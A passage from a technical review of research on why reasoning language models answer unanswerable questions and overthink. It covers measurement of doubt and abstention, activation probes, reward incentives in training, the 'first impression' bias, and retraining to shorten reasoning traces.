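- 95.5% of responses from DeepSeek-R1, starting at paragraph 2.0;
- 99.6% of responses from QwQ-32B, starting at paragraph 1.8;
- 100% of responses from S1.1-32B, starting at paragraph 1.6.

On the formulas with an undefined letter, every response from all four models showed doubt. Yet S1.1 abstained on fewer than a fifth of the questions in either set. Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can tell when a question is unsolvable but do not "dare" to abstain.

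The measure sets a low bar for doubt, since one paragraph anywhere in the response is enough and GPT-4o judged each paragraph without the rest of the trace. When S1.1 was asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, it first considered whether the symbols were standard or came from an unfamiliar context, which a judge could reasonably call doubt. It then wrote over 70 more paragraphs, considered counting the letters in the word "gamma", and answered 63, because γ and Ξ stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals.

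A judge also has many chances to make a mistake in a long response. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary paragraphs, it would flag at least one in about 81% of responses with 54 paragraphs, since 1 − 0.97⁵⁴ ≈ 0.81. But random errors at that rate would put the first flag at around paragraph 20 on average, well after the second paragraph. Either the models express doubt almost immediately, or GPT-4o treated routine opening remarks as doubt. Running the same judge on the complete questions would help decide between these explanations, but the published rates cover only the incomplete ones.

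### Detection, abstention, and abstention given detection

Gu and colleagues set a stricter standard and keep noticing separate from abstaining. For a set of under-specified questions, they define three rates:

- Detection rate = responses that recognise missing or ambiguous information ÷ all responses
- Overall abstention rate = responses whose final answer abstains ÷ all responses
- Abstention given detection = responses that both recognise the gap and abstain ÷ responses that recognise the gap

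For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the detection rate was 45.3% and the overall abstention rate was 18.6%. The researchers calculated how often the model abstained after detecting the gap as 18.6/45.3 = 41.1%, which assumes that it never abstains without recognising the gap. Five annotators checked 200 abstaining responses and found that all of them recognised it. This is unsurprising if the judge also reads the final answer, because an abstention that names the missing fact then automatically counts as detection.

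The table applies the rates to 1,000 under-specified questions for each of the two models in the study.

| Outcome | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the gap and abstained | 186 | 211 |
| Noticed the gap and answered anyway | 267 | 318 |
| Never noticed the gap | 547 | 471 |

The DeepSeek model failed to abstain on 814 questions, and on 547 of them (67%) it never noticed that something was missing. For the Qwen model the share was 60%. Gu and colleagues focus on the less common failure in both models, in which the model notices the gap but answers anyway, and they developed a training method aimed at it.

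The overall abstention rate is the rate at which the model notices gaps multiplied by the rate at which it abstains after noticing one, so fixing only one of them would not be enough. If the DeepSeek model abstained every time it noticed a gap but noticed no more gaps than before, it would abstain on 45.3% of the questions. If it noticed every gap but was no more likely than before to abstain after noticing one, it would abstain on 41.1%.

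### Why one study finds doubt in most traces and the other in half

The most similar models in the two studies are the distilled Qwen models with 32 and 14 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues found doubt in 83.3% of the larger model's responses, and Gu and colleagues found detection in 45.3% of the smaller model's. Response length doesn't explain the difference, since the averages were 2,302 and 2,606 tokens. Size may explain some of it, but the studies also differ in what their judges counted and which questions they used.

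Gu and colleagues gave their judge the question and the whole response, and asked whether the model had detected the missing conditions. This judge probably wouldn't count a passing "maybe it was on sale?" if the model then solved the problem as though nothing were wrong, but the paragraph-by-paragraph judge could. There is also better evidence that the whole-response judge is accurate. Five annotators labelled 300 responses by hand, and the judge agreed with their labels 95.67% of the time.

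The gaps in the questions were also harder to notice. When a grade-school problem is missing a number, the gap is usually obvious because the model can't finish the calculation. Gu and colleagues mixed such problems with AbstentionBench questions on history, mathematics, science and medicine. Many of these are multiple-choice, so a model can pick an option without noticing that something is missing.

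No one has run both judges on the same traces, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 83% and 45% comes from the judges rather than the questions. DeepSeek-R1's trace on the Kyle question would pass both tests, since the doubt appears early and the trace includes a plain statement that the price is impossible to determine.

The claim that reasoning models know a question is unanswerable but don't act on it is too broad. If a passing doubt counts as knowing, the claim covers about 95% of DeepSeek-R1's failures on GSM8K, assuming that the model doubted every question on which it abstained. If knowing requires clear recognition, and the questions come from a wider range of subjects, it covers only 33% to 40% of failures. In the rest, the model answered without recognising that anything was missing, so teaching it to trust its doubts would not help.

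### A quarter of the trace

When models notice that information is missing, they tend to do so early. Tsvilodub and colleagues split traces into sentences and had a judge model decide whether each one stated that information was missing. They told the judge to ignore general uncertainty, such as a model's remark that it is stuck, which made their instructions stricter than those of Fan and colleagues. A sentence that noted a missing value counted even if the model then assumed one.

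On unanswerable questions, models needed at most about a quarter of the trace to identify what was missing. The four small reasoning models that the researchers later retrained averaged 1,261 tokens on these questions. A model that identified the gap a quarter of the way through a trace of that length would write about 950 more tokens. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that this remainder may be redundant.

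The figure probably makes detection look somewhat earlier than it would be in ordinary use. The prompt told the models that information might be missing, so they had a reason to look for a gap from the start. The judge's mistakes also make detection look earlier, because a single false alarm early in a trace counts as the first detection. One of the researchers labelled more than 700 sentences by hand, and the judge's balanced accuracy on them (the average of its success rates on the two kinds of sentence) was 0.87. If it wrongly flagged 13% of ordinary sentences, the first false alarm would come at about the eighth sentence on average, which is well within the first quarter of a 60-sentence trace.

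The result fits the early doubts that Fan and colleagues found and the fourth paragraph of Kyle's trace. But the position of a detection in the trace doesn't show how often models fail to notice that a question is broken.

### Evidence from internal states

Signs that a model has noticed a gap may also appear outside its written trace. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; AAAI 2026 proceedings) examined the numbers that a model computes internally while it writes. The study tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from Synthetic Unanswerable Math, the competition problems that o3-mini had altered. The prompt told the models not to introduce assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if a problem lacked information.

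Many models sometimes failed to finish, so they neither abstained nor invented an answer. On the altered competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reached the 10,000-token limit without an answer 55.3% of the time and invented an answer 27.8% of the time. For Qwen3-14B, the corresponding rates were 27.8% and 17.9%. One unfinished trace was for a question about an operation ⊗ that the question never defined. The model kept returning to the same sentence of the question, suggested at one point that the problem lacked information, and then tried assuming that the operation was associative.

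Liu and colleagues first tested whether models could have abstained partway through. They interrupted failed traces at several points and made the model answer immediately. In more than half of the unfinished traces, the model correctly replied "I don't know" at one or more of these points. The share was smaller for traces that had ended in an invented answer, and it rose with model size. They also asked the models at each point to explain why the question was unanswerable, and most of the explanations were correct. But the request gave away that the question had no answer, so a correct explanation shows only that the model can find the flaw when told there is one.

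For the internal evidence they used probes. At each token, every layer of a model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(θ · x),

where x is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Here p is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. If so simple a classifier can sort the questions correctly, the activations must contain information that separates them.

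Liu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on traces from 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, sampling 1,000 tokens from each trace. They used another 200 pairs to choose the best layer for each model. To classify a new question, they averaged the probe's estimates over the tokens written so far and called the question unanswerable if the average exceeded 0.5. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and was above 80% for most models by the end of the trace.

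The table compares the probes with the models' own answers. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen unanswerable question a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The school problems come from Unanswerable Math Word Problems, which the researchers did not use to train the probes.

| Model | AUROC, competition problems | Abstention, competition problems | AUROC, school problems | Abstention, school problems |
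|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.879 | 16.9% | 0.871 | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.912 | 21.1% | 0.926 | 47.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.908 | 37.0% | 0.930 | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.925 | 47.2% | 0.967 | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.936 | 54.2% | 0.970 | 82.3% |

The probes worked almost as well on the Llama model as on Qwen3-14B, although Qwen3-14B abstained about three times as often on the competition problems. This is the best evidence that models often have the information they need to abstain even when they answer. The results on school problems make it less likely that the probes only learned quirks in how o3-mini rewrites questions.

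The probes don't establish that the model knew a question was unanswerable before it wrote so. They read activations from the trace, so once a model has written that a problem lacks information, the activations presumably reflect those words. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote ten times as many hedging words when a number was missing, so a probe could learn to recognise hesitant writing instead of a missing premise. Both possibilities fit the finding that accuracy improves as the trace gets longer. A probe that worked on the question alone, before the model had written its first token, would be more convincing evidence of knowledge that the trace doesn't reveal.

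Liu and colleagues also suggest that models fail to act on this information when their inclination to abstain is too weak to end the reasoning, which would make noticing a matter of degree. They interrupted traces at different points and, when the model replied "I don't know", calculated its confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the most likely tokens in the reply. In traces that ended in failure, the model gave this reply at fewer of the stopping points, and with lower confidence, than in traces that ended in abstention. But we would expect some difference of this kind, because they sorted the traces by whether the model eventually abstained. The researchers use the probe to trigger a warning while the model is still reasoning.

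### Whether the written doubt affects the answer

All of these methods treat doubt in a trace, or a signal in the activations, as a sign of what the model has noticed. But a written doubt may have no effect on the answer. In Kyle's trace, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly stated that nobody could calculate the price and then calculated it. It might have given the same answer without those sentences. A model that has learned from training to include "wait" and "perhaps" in its reasoning could also write doubts out of stylistic habit, and some of the doubts in the first paragraph or two may be of this kind.

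The same uncertainty applies to the probes, since a classifier can find information in activations that the model never uses when it chooses its answer. The interruptions by Liu and colleagues come closer to a causal test because they change what happens after the doubt. They show that a model can abstain at some points in a trace that would otherwise end in failure. But interrupting also forces an answer before the model has worked one out, which could make "I don't know" more likely even if the model hasn't noticed a missing premise.

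A direct test would change only the model's statements that information is missing. Researchers could delete these statements from a trace, have the model complete its answer from the edited trace, and check whether it abstains less often. They could also insert one into the trace for a complete question and check whether the model begins to abstain. If neither edit changed the answers, the 45.3% detection rate would describe what the model writes but not explain why it answers or abstains.

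## What training on well-posed problems explains

DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the price of Kyle's book was impossible to determine and then gave a price anyway. The way developers train reasoning models may explain this. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards a final answer that matches the recorded one, and a response that declines to answer never matches. The reward is also the same whether the model reaches the answer in 40 tokens or in 4,000. Researchers have tested the effect on refusals directly, by training models and counting how often they refuse to answer, but there is less evidence about the effect on length.

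### Why guessing scores better than abstaining

Suppose that every training question has an answer, and that a correct response gets a reward of 1 and any other response gets 0. A model with probability p of being right then gets an average reward of p if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering gives a higher average reward whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a model trained with GRPO makes eight attempts at one question. Two are right, four are wrong, and two state that the question can't be answered. The average reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The right attempts score 0.75 above the average and the other six score 0.25 below it, so training discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question, so the pressure against abstaining comes from questions the model sometimes solves.

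Scoring abstention as 0 is reasonable on these questions, since a model that declines a solvable problem has failed. But if every training question has an answer, the model is never rewarded for abstaining and gets no practice distinguishing questions it can't solve from unanswerable ones. An experiment is needed to show whether the tendency to answer carries over to questions with missing premises.

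The argument also depends on there being no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer lost w points, a guess with probability p of being right would score p − (1 − p)w on average, and abstaining would be better whenever p was below w/(1 + w). With w = 1, a model should abstain if its guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

The same reasoning applies to length. A 200-token check that corrects half of all errors raises p by 0.10 when the first answer is right 80% of the time, and by 0.005 when it is right 99% of the time. Without a length penalty, the check increases the reward in both cases. If each token carried a penalty of 0.0001 points, the check would carry a penalty of 0.02, which is less than the gain in the first case but more than the gain in the second.

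Without a token penalty, training doesn't discourage a model from checking easy answers. It doesn't encourage checking on 2 plus 3 either, because p is already about 1 and another check can't raise it. By this argument, QwQ wrote thirteen solutions for that sum out of a habit it learned on harder problems.

### When some questions reward a refusal

The calculation changes if some training questions have no answer and the model is rewarded for refusing them. Song and colleagues gave the model 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable question, 1 for refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The derivation below is not theirs, but it assumes only their rule.

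Let q be the model's estimate of the probability that a question is unanswerable, and p its chance of being right if the question does have an answer. Then

reward for abstaining = q,

reward for answering = (1 − q)p.

Abstaining is better when q > (1 − q)p, which rearranges to

q > p / (1 + p).

The table shows this threshold for four levels of difficulty. It also shows what a model should do if it estimates a one in four chance that the question is unanswerable, so that abstaining earns 0.25.

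| Chance of solving it if answerable (p) | Abstain if q exceeds | Reward for answering at q = 0.25 | Better choice at q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.675 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.375 | Answer |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.188 | Abstain |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.075 | Abstain |

In the last two rows, the question probably has an answer, and three out of four refusals would be mistakes. Refusing still earns more because the model would probably get the answer wrong. The rule therefore predicts that a model trained this way will wrongly refuse hard problems more often than easy ones.

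The share of unanswerable questions in the training data also matters, because a model that can't tell them from answerable ones can do no better than use that share as q. If 10% of the questions are unanswerable, such a model should refuse only when p is below 0.11. At 30% it should refuse when p is below 0.43, and at 50% it should refuse whenever p is below 1.

### Four models with and without unanswerable problems

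In the May 2025 experiment, Song and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two instruction-tuned ones, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards for other attempts at the same question. The 40,007 training problems came from the collection of competition problems that o3-mini had altered to make Synthetic Unanswerable Math. The researchers replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of these problems with their altered versions.

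After training on data with no unanswerable problems, all four models refused less often on all three tests of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of 600 questions from the Unanswerable Math Word Problems before training and 8% after. The researchers report that the largest reductions were more than 80% of the original refusal rate.

At the start of training, the models' average refusal rates over the three tests were only between 0 and 20%. Training removed most of this weak tendency to refuse, so the loss was smaller than the 80% figure alone would make it seem.

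In one of their examples, a model invents the missing fact. In the original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number must be 7, from a list that ran from 1 to 69. The altered version omits the starting number. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits the stated facts, because the numbers from 27 to 44 without 37 have the right average, but the question doesn't give the list's length. A model whose training included altered problems wrote that both the first number and the length were unknown, and replied "I don't know".

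The next table gives the results after training. The first figure in each cell is for training with no unanswerable problems, and the second is for training with 10% unanswerable problems. SelfAware is a set of 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all the aliens are.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
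| **Refusal rate** | | | | |
| Unanswerable Math Word Problems | 0% → 4% | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
| SelfAware | 16% → 35% | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| Synthetic Unanswerable Math | 0% → 1% | 1% → 73% | 2% → 90% | 0% → 75% |
| **Accuracy** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 80% → 80% | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| MATH500 | 70% → 70% | 70% → 70% | 72% → 72% | 43% → 40% |
| OlympiadBench | 23% → 22% | 25% → 23% | 25% → 23% | 11% → 9% |
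| Minerva (undergraduate level) | 17% → 17% | 24% → 22% | 23% → 19% | 17% → 19% |
| AMC23 (school competition) | 57% → 47% | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The effect is very large for the three larger models. Replacing a tenth of the data raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 1% to 81% on unanswerable school problems written by other researchers, so the model was not just recognising quirks in o3-mini's writing. Nothing else in the training changed, which makes this the best evidence that models invent answers because of which questions they are trained on and whether they are rewarded for refusing.

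Every question came with the instruction to reply "I don't know", so when all the questions were solvable, the model was never rewarded for using that phrase. Training with prompts that don't mention refusing would not discourage the phrase so directly. Part of the fall in refusals could also be a change in wording, because only the exact phrase counts as a refusal.

Song and colleagues argue that the SelfAware results show models reasoning about the limits of their knowledge, since the training contained only mathematics. But their version of SelfAware contains no answerable questions, and all five accuracy tests are mathematical or scientific. A model that refused every question outside those subjects would score 100% on SelfAware. The test also needs answerable factual questions, for the same reason that each broken word problem needs an answerable version.

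### The price in accuracy

Most of the accuracy losses are between 0 and 5 points, and Song and colleagues call them minimal. They list Llama's loss on GSM8K as 1 point, but by their own figures it is 4 points, from 83% to 79%. The biggest losses are on AMC23, where the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points.

On GSM8K and MATH500, no model lost more than about 7% of the problems it had been solving, but the models lost 12% to 20% on AMC23 and 4% to 18% on OlympiadBench. At first sight, this pattern seems to fit the prediction that models will refuse hard problems too often.

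There are three reasons for doubt. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so an 8-point fall is about three problems, even though the researchers averaged eight runs. The losses should have been greatest on OlympiadBench and Minerva, where the models did worst, but Llama improved on Minerva. And Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which lost the most on AMC23, had hardly learned to refuse math problems. It refused 1% of Synthetic Unanswerable Math and 4% of the altered school problems, so it is unlikely to have refused enough AMC23 problems to lose 10 points. A direct test would count refusals on the answerable problems, because accuracy alone doesn't separate a refusal from a wrong answer.

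The training data probably causes some wrongful refusals. The researchers' review of o3-mini's work suggests that about one in eight of the altered training problems still has an answer, and a model earns a point for refusing those too.

Accuracy on answerable problems fell further when unanswerable problems made up a larger share of training. At a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B refused about 95% of unanswerable questions on average, but its average accuracy on the answerable tests fell from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's fell from 36% to 25%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 50% and 53% at every share. A model that couldn't distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions would have refused everything at a 50% share and scored close to zero on the answerable tests. These models kept most of their accuracy, so they had learned to distinguish many of the questions.

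The smallest model also learned to refuse unanswerable questions, but only when they made up a larger share of the training problems. With 30% unanswerable problems, it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the answerable tests held at about 49%. So it could tell the two apart, but 10% was not enough to bring out that ability. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model already sometimes produces. A model that almost never writes "I don't know" will rarely be rewarded for it, and even less often if only one question in ten offers that reward. The speed of learning fits this explanation. The instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, took 100 to 150.

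### One model after each stage of training

Training stages other than reinforcement learning on solvable problems also affect abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues studied the stages separately using Tülu 3, a series of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released a copy of the model after each stage, so anyone can test how it changes during training.

Tülu 3 starts from the base version of Llama 3.1. It is trained first on examples of instructions carried out well, then on pairs of responses with one marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems and on instructions where a program can check whether the response complies. The table shows the average abstention rate on AbstentionBench's unanswerable questions and the average accuracy on its answerable ones after each stage.

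| Training completed | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| Instruction examples | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| Preference pairs | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| Checkable rewards | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Abstention fell after the last training stage, as the reward argument predicts, and Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the clear-cut reward has an undue influence on how models handle uncertain questions. But it fell by only two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. In the researchers' own check, the judge that labelled the responses was wrong about 12% of the time, so differences this small are weak evidence. Over the full training, abstention rose in both models, by 7 and 17 points.

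On questions with underspecified context, which include those with missing premises, the biggest drop came after the first stage, when the 8B model learned from examples of instructions carried out well. Kirichenko and colleagues think the examples may have included too few questions of this kind. If so, the same gap in the data can do harm even without any reward for correct answers, because a model can learn to always answer by imitating thousands of responses in which the assistant does so.

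Tülu 3 is a weak test of the reward argument for another reason. Its last training stage changed accuracy by one point in the 8B model and not at all in the 70B model, so that stage probably involved much less reinforcement learning than the training that produced DeepSeek-R1. The improvement in the middle stages is also uncertain because the training data for Tülu 3 included part of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline, and AbstentionBench uses questions from the same collection.

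The drop after reinforcement learning is much smaller than the drop after learning from written reasoning traces. In the same set of averages, the score falls 20 points from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct (66%) to its version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (46%), and 28 points from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (71%) to S1.1 (43%). The average fall is 24 points, so the 24% drop that Kirichenko and colleagues report must be in percentage points.

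### Fifty responses from DeepSeek-R1

The reasoning training of those two models did not reward correct answers, so the reward argument can apply to them only indirectly. Fan and colleagues propose that overthinking on questions with missing premises begins in models trained by reinforcement learning and spreads to other models through distillation.

To test the second step, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 responses that DeepSeek-R1 had written to the formulas with an undefined letter. They then tested it on GSM8K questions with and without a number removed. The trained model wrote much more than the original on both kinds of question and abstained less often on the incomplete ones. Unlike the original, it also wrote more on incomplete questions than on complete ones.

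The student learned from formulas such as ln(a + b) but showed the same habit on word problems about books and sprints, so it did not simply memorise how to treat undefined letters. It also learned from strikingly few examples, although they were long. In Fan and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on these formulas and abstained on three of the 50. If the training responses were similar, the student saw about 240,000 tokens of reasoning, and the judge would have counted nearly every trace as ending in a definite answer.

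The result is harder to interpret because all 50 examples demonstrated a bad response to a missing premise. The student may have learned specifically to answer broken questions, or it may have learned only to write long traces, with the other changes following from that. Training on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to complete questions would have been a useful comparison, but Fan and colleagues don't report one. S1.1 and the distilled models also rarely abstain on GSM8K, though nobody trained them specifically on broken formulas, which suggests that ordinary traces are enough to pass on the habit. The 50-example experiment covers one model with 7 billion parameters.

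### What the refusal experiments leave out

Song et al. and Kirichenko et al. measured how often models refuse and how often they are right. Their experiments show that training can make a model more or less likely to invent an answer, but not that training lengthens the trace. A model could learn to refuse reliably and still take thousands of tokens to do so.

Fan and colleagues hypothesize that models write long responses because the reinforcement learning stage doesn't do enough to limit length. They note that most developers reward correct answers and the right format, and that some also reward more steps or greater length to encourage thorough reasoning. A model can then raise its score by exploring more, whether or not the question needs it. They didn't test the hypothesis by training the same model with and without a length penalty. Their distillation test shows how lengthy traces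 spread from one model to another, but not how the first model came to write them.

The hypothesis explains why nothing stops a model from writing a great deal, but not why a missing premise makes it write two or three times more than usual. Training on solvable problems may teach a model to keep working until it finds an answer that passes a check. On a complete question, it usually finds one quickly. On the question about Kyle's book, every candidate price fails the same check, and in its trace DeepSeek-R1 returns to the question again and again to look for a discount. This account fits the trace, but no experiment has yet isolated the mechanism.

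### An early guess that conflicts with the reasoning

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, propose a different explanation for long reasoning. They suggest that as soon as a model reads the question, it forms a rough guess at the answer, which they call an internal bias. If its later reasoning reaches a different answer, it keeps reflecting.

One simple example is counting the r's in "strawberry". DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess is two. In its trace it spells out the word, counts three, and writes "But I thought strawberry has two Rs". It counts three again and repeats the objection several more times before answering three.

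The researchers measured the guess by closing the model's reasoning before it began, which forced an immediate answer. They did this 64 times per question with different wordings, and calculated how far these answers were from the one the model gave after reasoning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on counting letters, multiple-choice logic puzzles, and problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

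The immediate answers were often wrong. On the 30 AIME 2024 problems, DeepSeek-R1 got 77% right after reasoning and 3% right without it. The researchers then split each test's questions into two halves by the size of the gap between the immediate answer and the final one. On letter counting in Chinese, the logic puzzles and AIME 2024, the models wrote 21% to 43% more tokens for the half with the larger gap.

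Hard questions might cause both bad guesses and long traces. Dang and colleagues checked this by measuring how much the model wrote before it first reached an answer. The amount was almost the same for questions with small and large gaps, and most of the difference in length came afterwards, when the model was reconsidering. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation, though a question can be easy to get wrong without taking long to attempt.

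### Two tests of cause

The researchers then ran two experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to test whether the early guess causes the extra reflection. In the first, they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model gave an answer in its trace. The model could still see its own reasoning when deciding whether to continue. The table shows the effect, including how much the deletion shortened the text after the first answer.

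| Test | Tokens up to first answer | Total tokens, question kept | Total tokens, question deleted | Later text removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting, English | 259 | 541 | 453 | 31% | 93.8% → 93.2% |
| Letter counting, Chinese | 245 | 1,082 | 783 | 36% | 73.4% → 72.9% |
| Logic puzzles | 4,922 | 6,321 | 5,858 | 33% | 27.2% → 29.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 5,023 | 10,796 | 7,706 | 54% | 63.3% → 66.7% |
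| AIME 2025 | 4,323 | 13,429 | 10,303 | 34% | 36.7% → 46.7% |

Accuracy barely changed, so most of the deleted reflection was useless. The gains on AIME were one problem and three problems out of 30, and the researchers attribute them mainly to cases where the original model had got stuck repeating itself.

The experiment shows that access to the question prolongs reasoning, but not that the early guess is responsible, because deleting the question removes much more than the guess. A model that can't reread the question has less to check its answer against and might stop sooner even if it had never made a guess. Even after the deletion, 46% to 69% of the later text remained.

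The second experiment changes the guess itself and is more convincing. The researchers took 500 letter-counting questions on which the immediate answers were close to the final one and 500 on which they were far from it. For each question, they wrote 50 differently worded statements of an answer, false for the first group and true for the second. They trained the model on these statements and then asked it the question. As a control, they trained the model on similar statements about other questions.

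| Questions | Statements in training | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess close to the answer | False, about other questions | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Guess close to the answer | False, about this question | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Guess far from the answer | True, about other questions | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Guess far from the answer | True, about this question | 412.1 | 76.6% |

A false belief about the answer made the reasoning 28% longer, and a true one made it 31% shorter. The control rules out the extra training alone as the cause. This is good evidence that a conflict between what a model expects and what it works out can cause extra reflection, at least for one 14-billion-parameter model on one kind of question.

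Dang and colleagues also looked at attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes the next one. Just before the model wrote a word such as "wait", the weight on the question rose to more than four times its usual level. They think this may be how the guess influences the model again late in a long trace.

### How far the early guess goes

*The First Impression Problem*, accepted as a poster at ICLR 2026, uses only questions that have a definite answer, so it doesn't test why a missing premise makes a model write more. The paper notes that it isn't clear what an early guess would be on an open-ended question.

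The account also doesn't explain the best-known example of overthinking. A model asked for 2 plus 3 surely guesses 5 and then works out 5, so the guess and the worked answer don't conflict, but QwQ still solved the sum thirteen times. In Dang and colleagues' own figures, DeepSeek-R1 used 557 tokens on average to count letters in a word in the half of the Chinese questions where the guess was closest to the answer, and 736 in the other half. The conflict explains the 179 extra tokens, but most of the 557 need another explanation.

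Dang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning with checkable answers may encourage models to check themselves repeatedly. They list this as a possible origin of the bias, along with false knowledge from the training data. Training could then produce a general habit of checking, and an early guess could determine on which questions the checking becomes excessive.

The two accounts might also combine to explain overthinking on questions with missing premises. A model trained only on questions that have answers may begin by expecting an answer, then reason its way to the conclusion that there is none, and this conflict may send it back to the question. That would explain why DeepSeek-R1 asked itself whether Kyle's problem was a trick question or part of a larger set. This is speculation, but researchers could test it with the method of Dang and colleagues. They could force immediate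 answers to incomplete questions and check whether models write longer traces on the questions where they guess a definite number than on those where they immediately say that something is missing.

Retraining can shorten a model's traces without removing the conflict. Dang and colleagues tried several existing ways to shorten reasoning, including Chen and colleagues' method of retraining a model on short correct solutions. That method roughly halved trace length on letter counting, but the model still wrote 27% more on questions where its guess was far from the answer, compared with 32% more before retraining.

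### o1 as a counterexample

o1's results suggest that reinforcement learning with checkable answers doesn't always destroy abstention. o1 had the highest abstention rate in Fan and colleagues' GSM8K test. Its average on AbstentionBench was 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69% and far above the averages of the two open reasoning models.

Training a model to reason therefore does not necessarily make it invent answers. A model may still learn to do so when its training never rewards abstaining. The o1 results don't rule this out, because OpenAI may have rewarded abstaining in training. Song and colleagues' results show that including a fairly small share of unanswerable problems is enough to teach a model to abstain. OpenAI could also have restored abstaining later by tuning o1 on human judgements of which response is better.

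That defence is too easy to rely on, because outsiders don't know what questions OpenAI used and can explain any reasoning model's success or failure at abstaining by supposing that its training did or didn't include the right ones. Extra training after the reasoning stage isn't always enough either, since DeepSeek-R1 had a final round for helpfulness and harmlessness and still rarely abstained. The best evidence for the weaker claim is still the controlled comparison, in which Song and colleagues changed only the share of unanswerable problems.

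o1 also wrote far more when a number was missing, so whatever OpenAI did to keep it abstaining didn't make it abstain quickly. Rewarding refusals encourages a model to end with the right response, but not to stop sooner unless length is penalized.

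## Retraining models to stop and abstain

Song and colleagues got three of their four models to refuse most unanswerable questions by making a tenth of the training problems unanswerable, but they did not try to shorten the reasoning. Three other groups have retrained reasoning models to stop sooner. Chen and colleagues taught a model to stop soon after its first correct answer to a solvable problem. Both Gu and colleagues and Tsvilodub and colleagues trained models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, rewarding them for abstaining and for stopping afterwards.

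### Training on shortened solutions

Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own responses. For each mathematics problem in the training set, they used the shortest correct response out of ten as the example to follow.

The researchers compared several ways of training on these examples. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to reproduce the short response, barely reduced the average length on MATH500, from 2,408 tokens to 2,360. The other methods were forms of preference optimisation, which gives the model a preferred and a rejected response to the same problem and makes the preferred one more likely. In early trials, using the longest of the ten samples as the rejected response worked better than using the model's greedy-decoding response, possibly because the contrast was clearer, although the greedy response is closest to what a user would see. SimPO, which includes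 a correction for response length, shortened responses the most, by 22%, so the researchers used it from then on.

Even the shortest correct responses usually contained more than one solution. The researchers therefore cut them down according to three different rules:

- **First correct solution.** Keep everything up to the first correct answer and delete the rest.
- **First correct solution plus reflection.** Also keep the next solution that reaches the correct answer, so that the model still sees an example of checking.
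- **Greedily diverse solutions.** Keep adding solutions as long as each one uses a new strategy.

The table shows the training examples that each rule produced and how QwQ did on MATH500 after training on them.

| Preferred response | Solutions per example | Tokens per example | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | – | – | 93.0% | 2,408 |
| Shortest correct response, uncut | 2.5 | 1,051 | 92.4% | 1,872 |
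| First correct solution | 1.1 | 681 | 91.0% | 1,016 |
| First correct solution plus reflection | 1.9 | 879 | 92.8% | 1,331 |
| Greedily diverse solutions | 1.6 | 857 | 91.8% | 1,286 |

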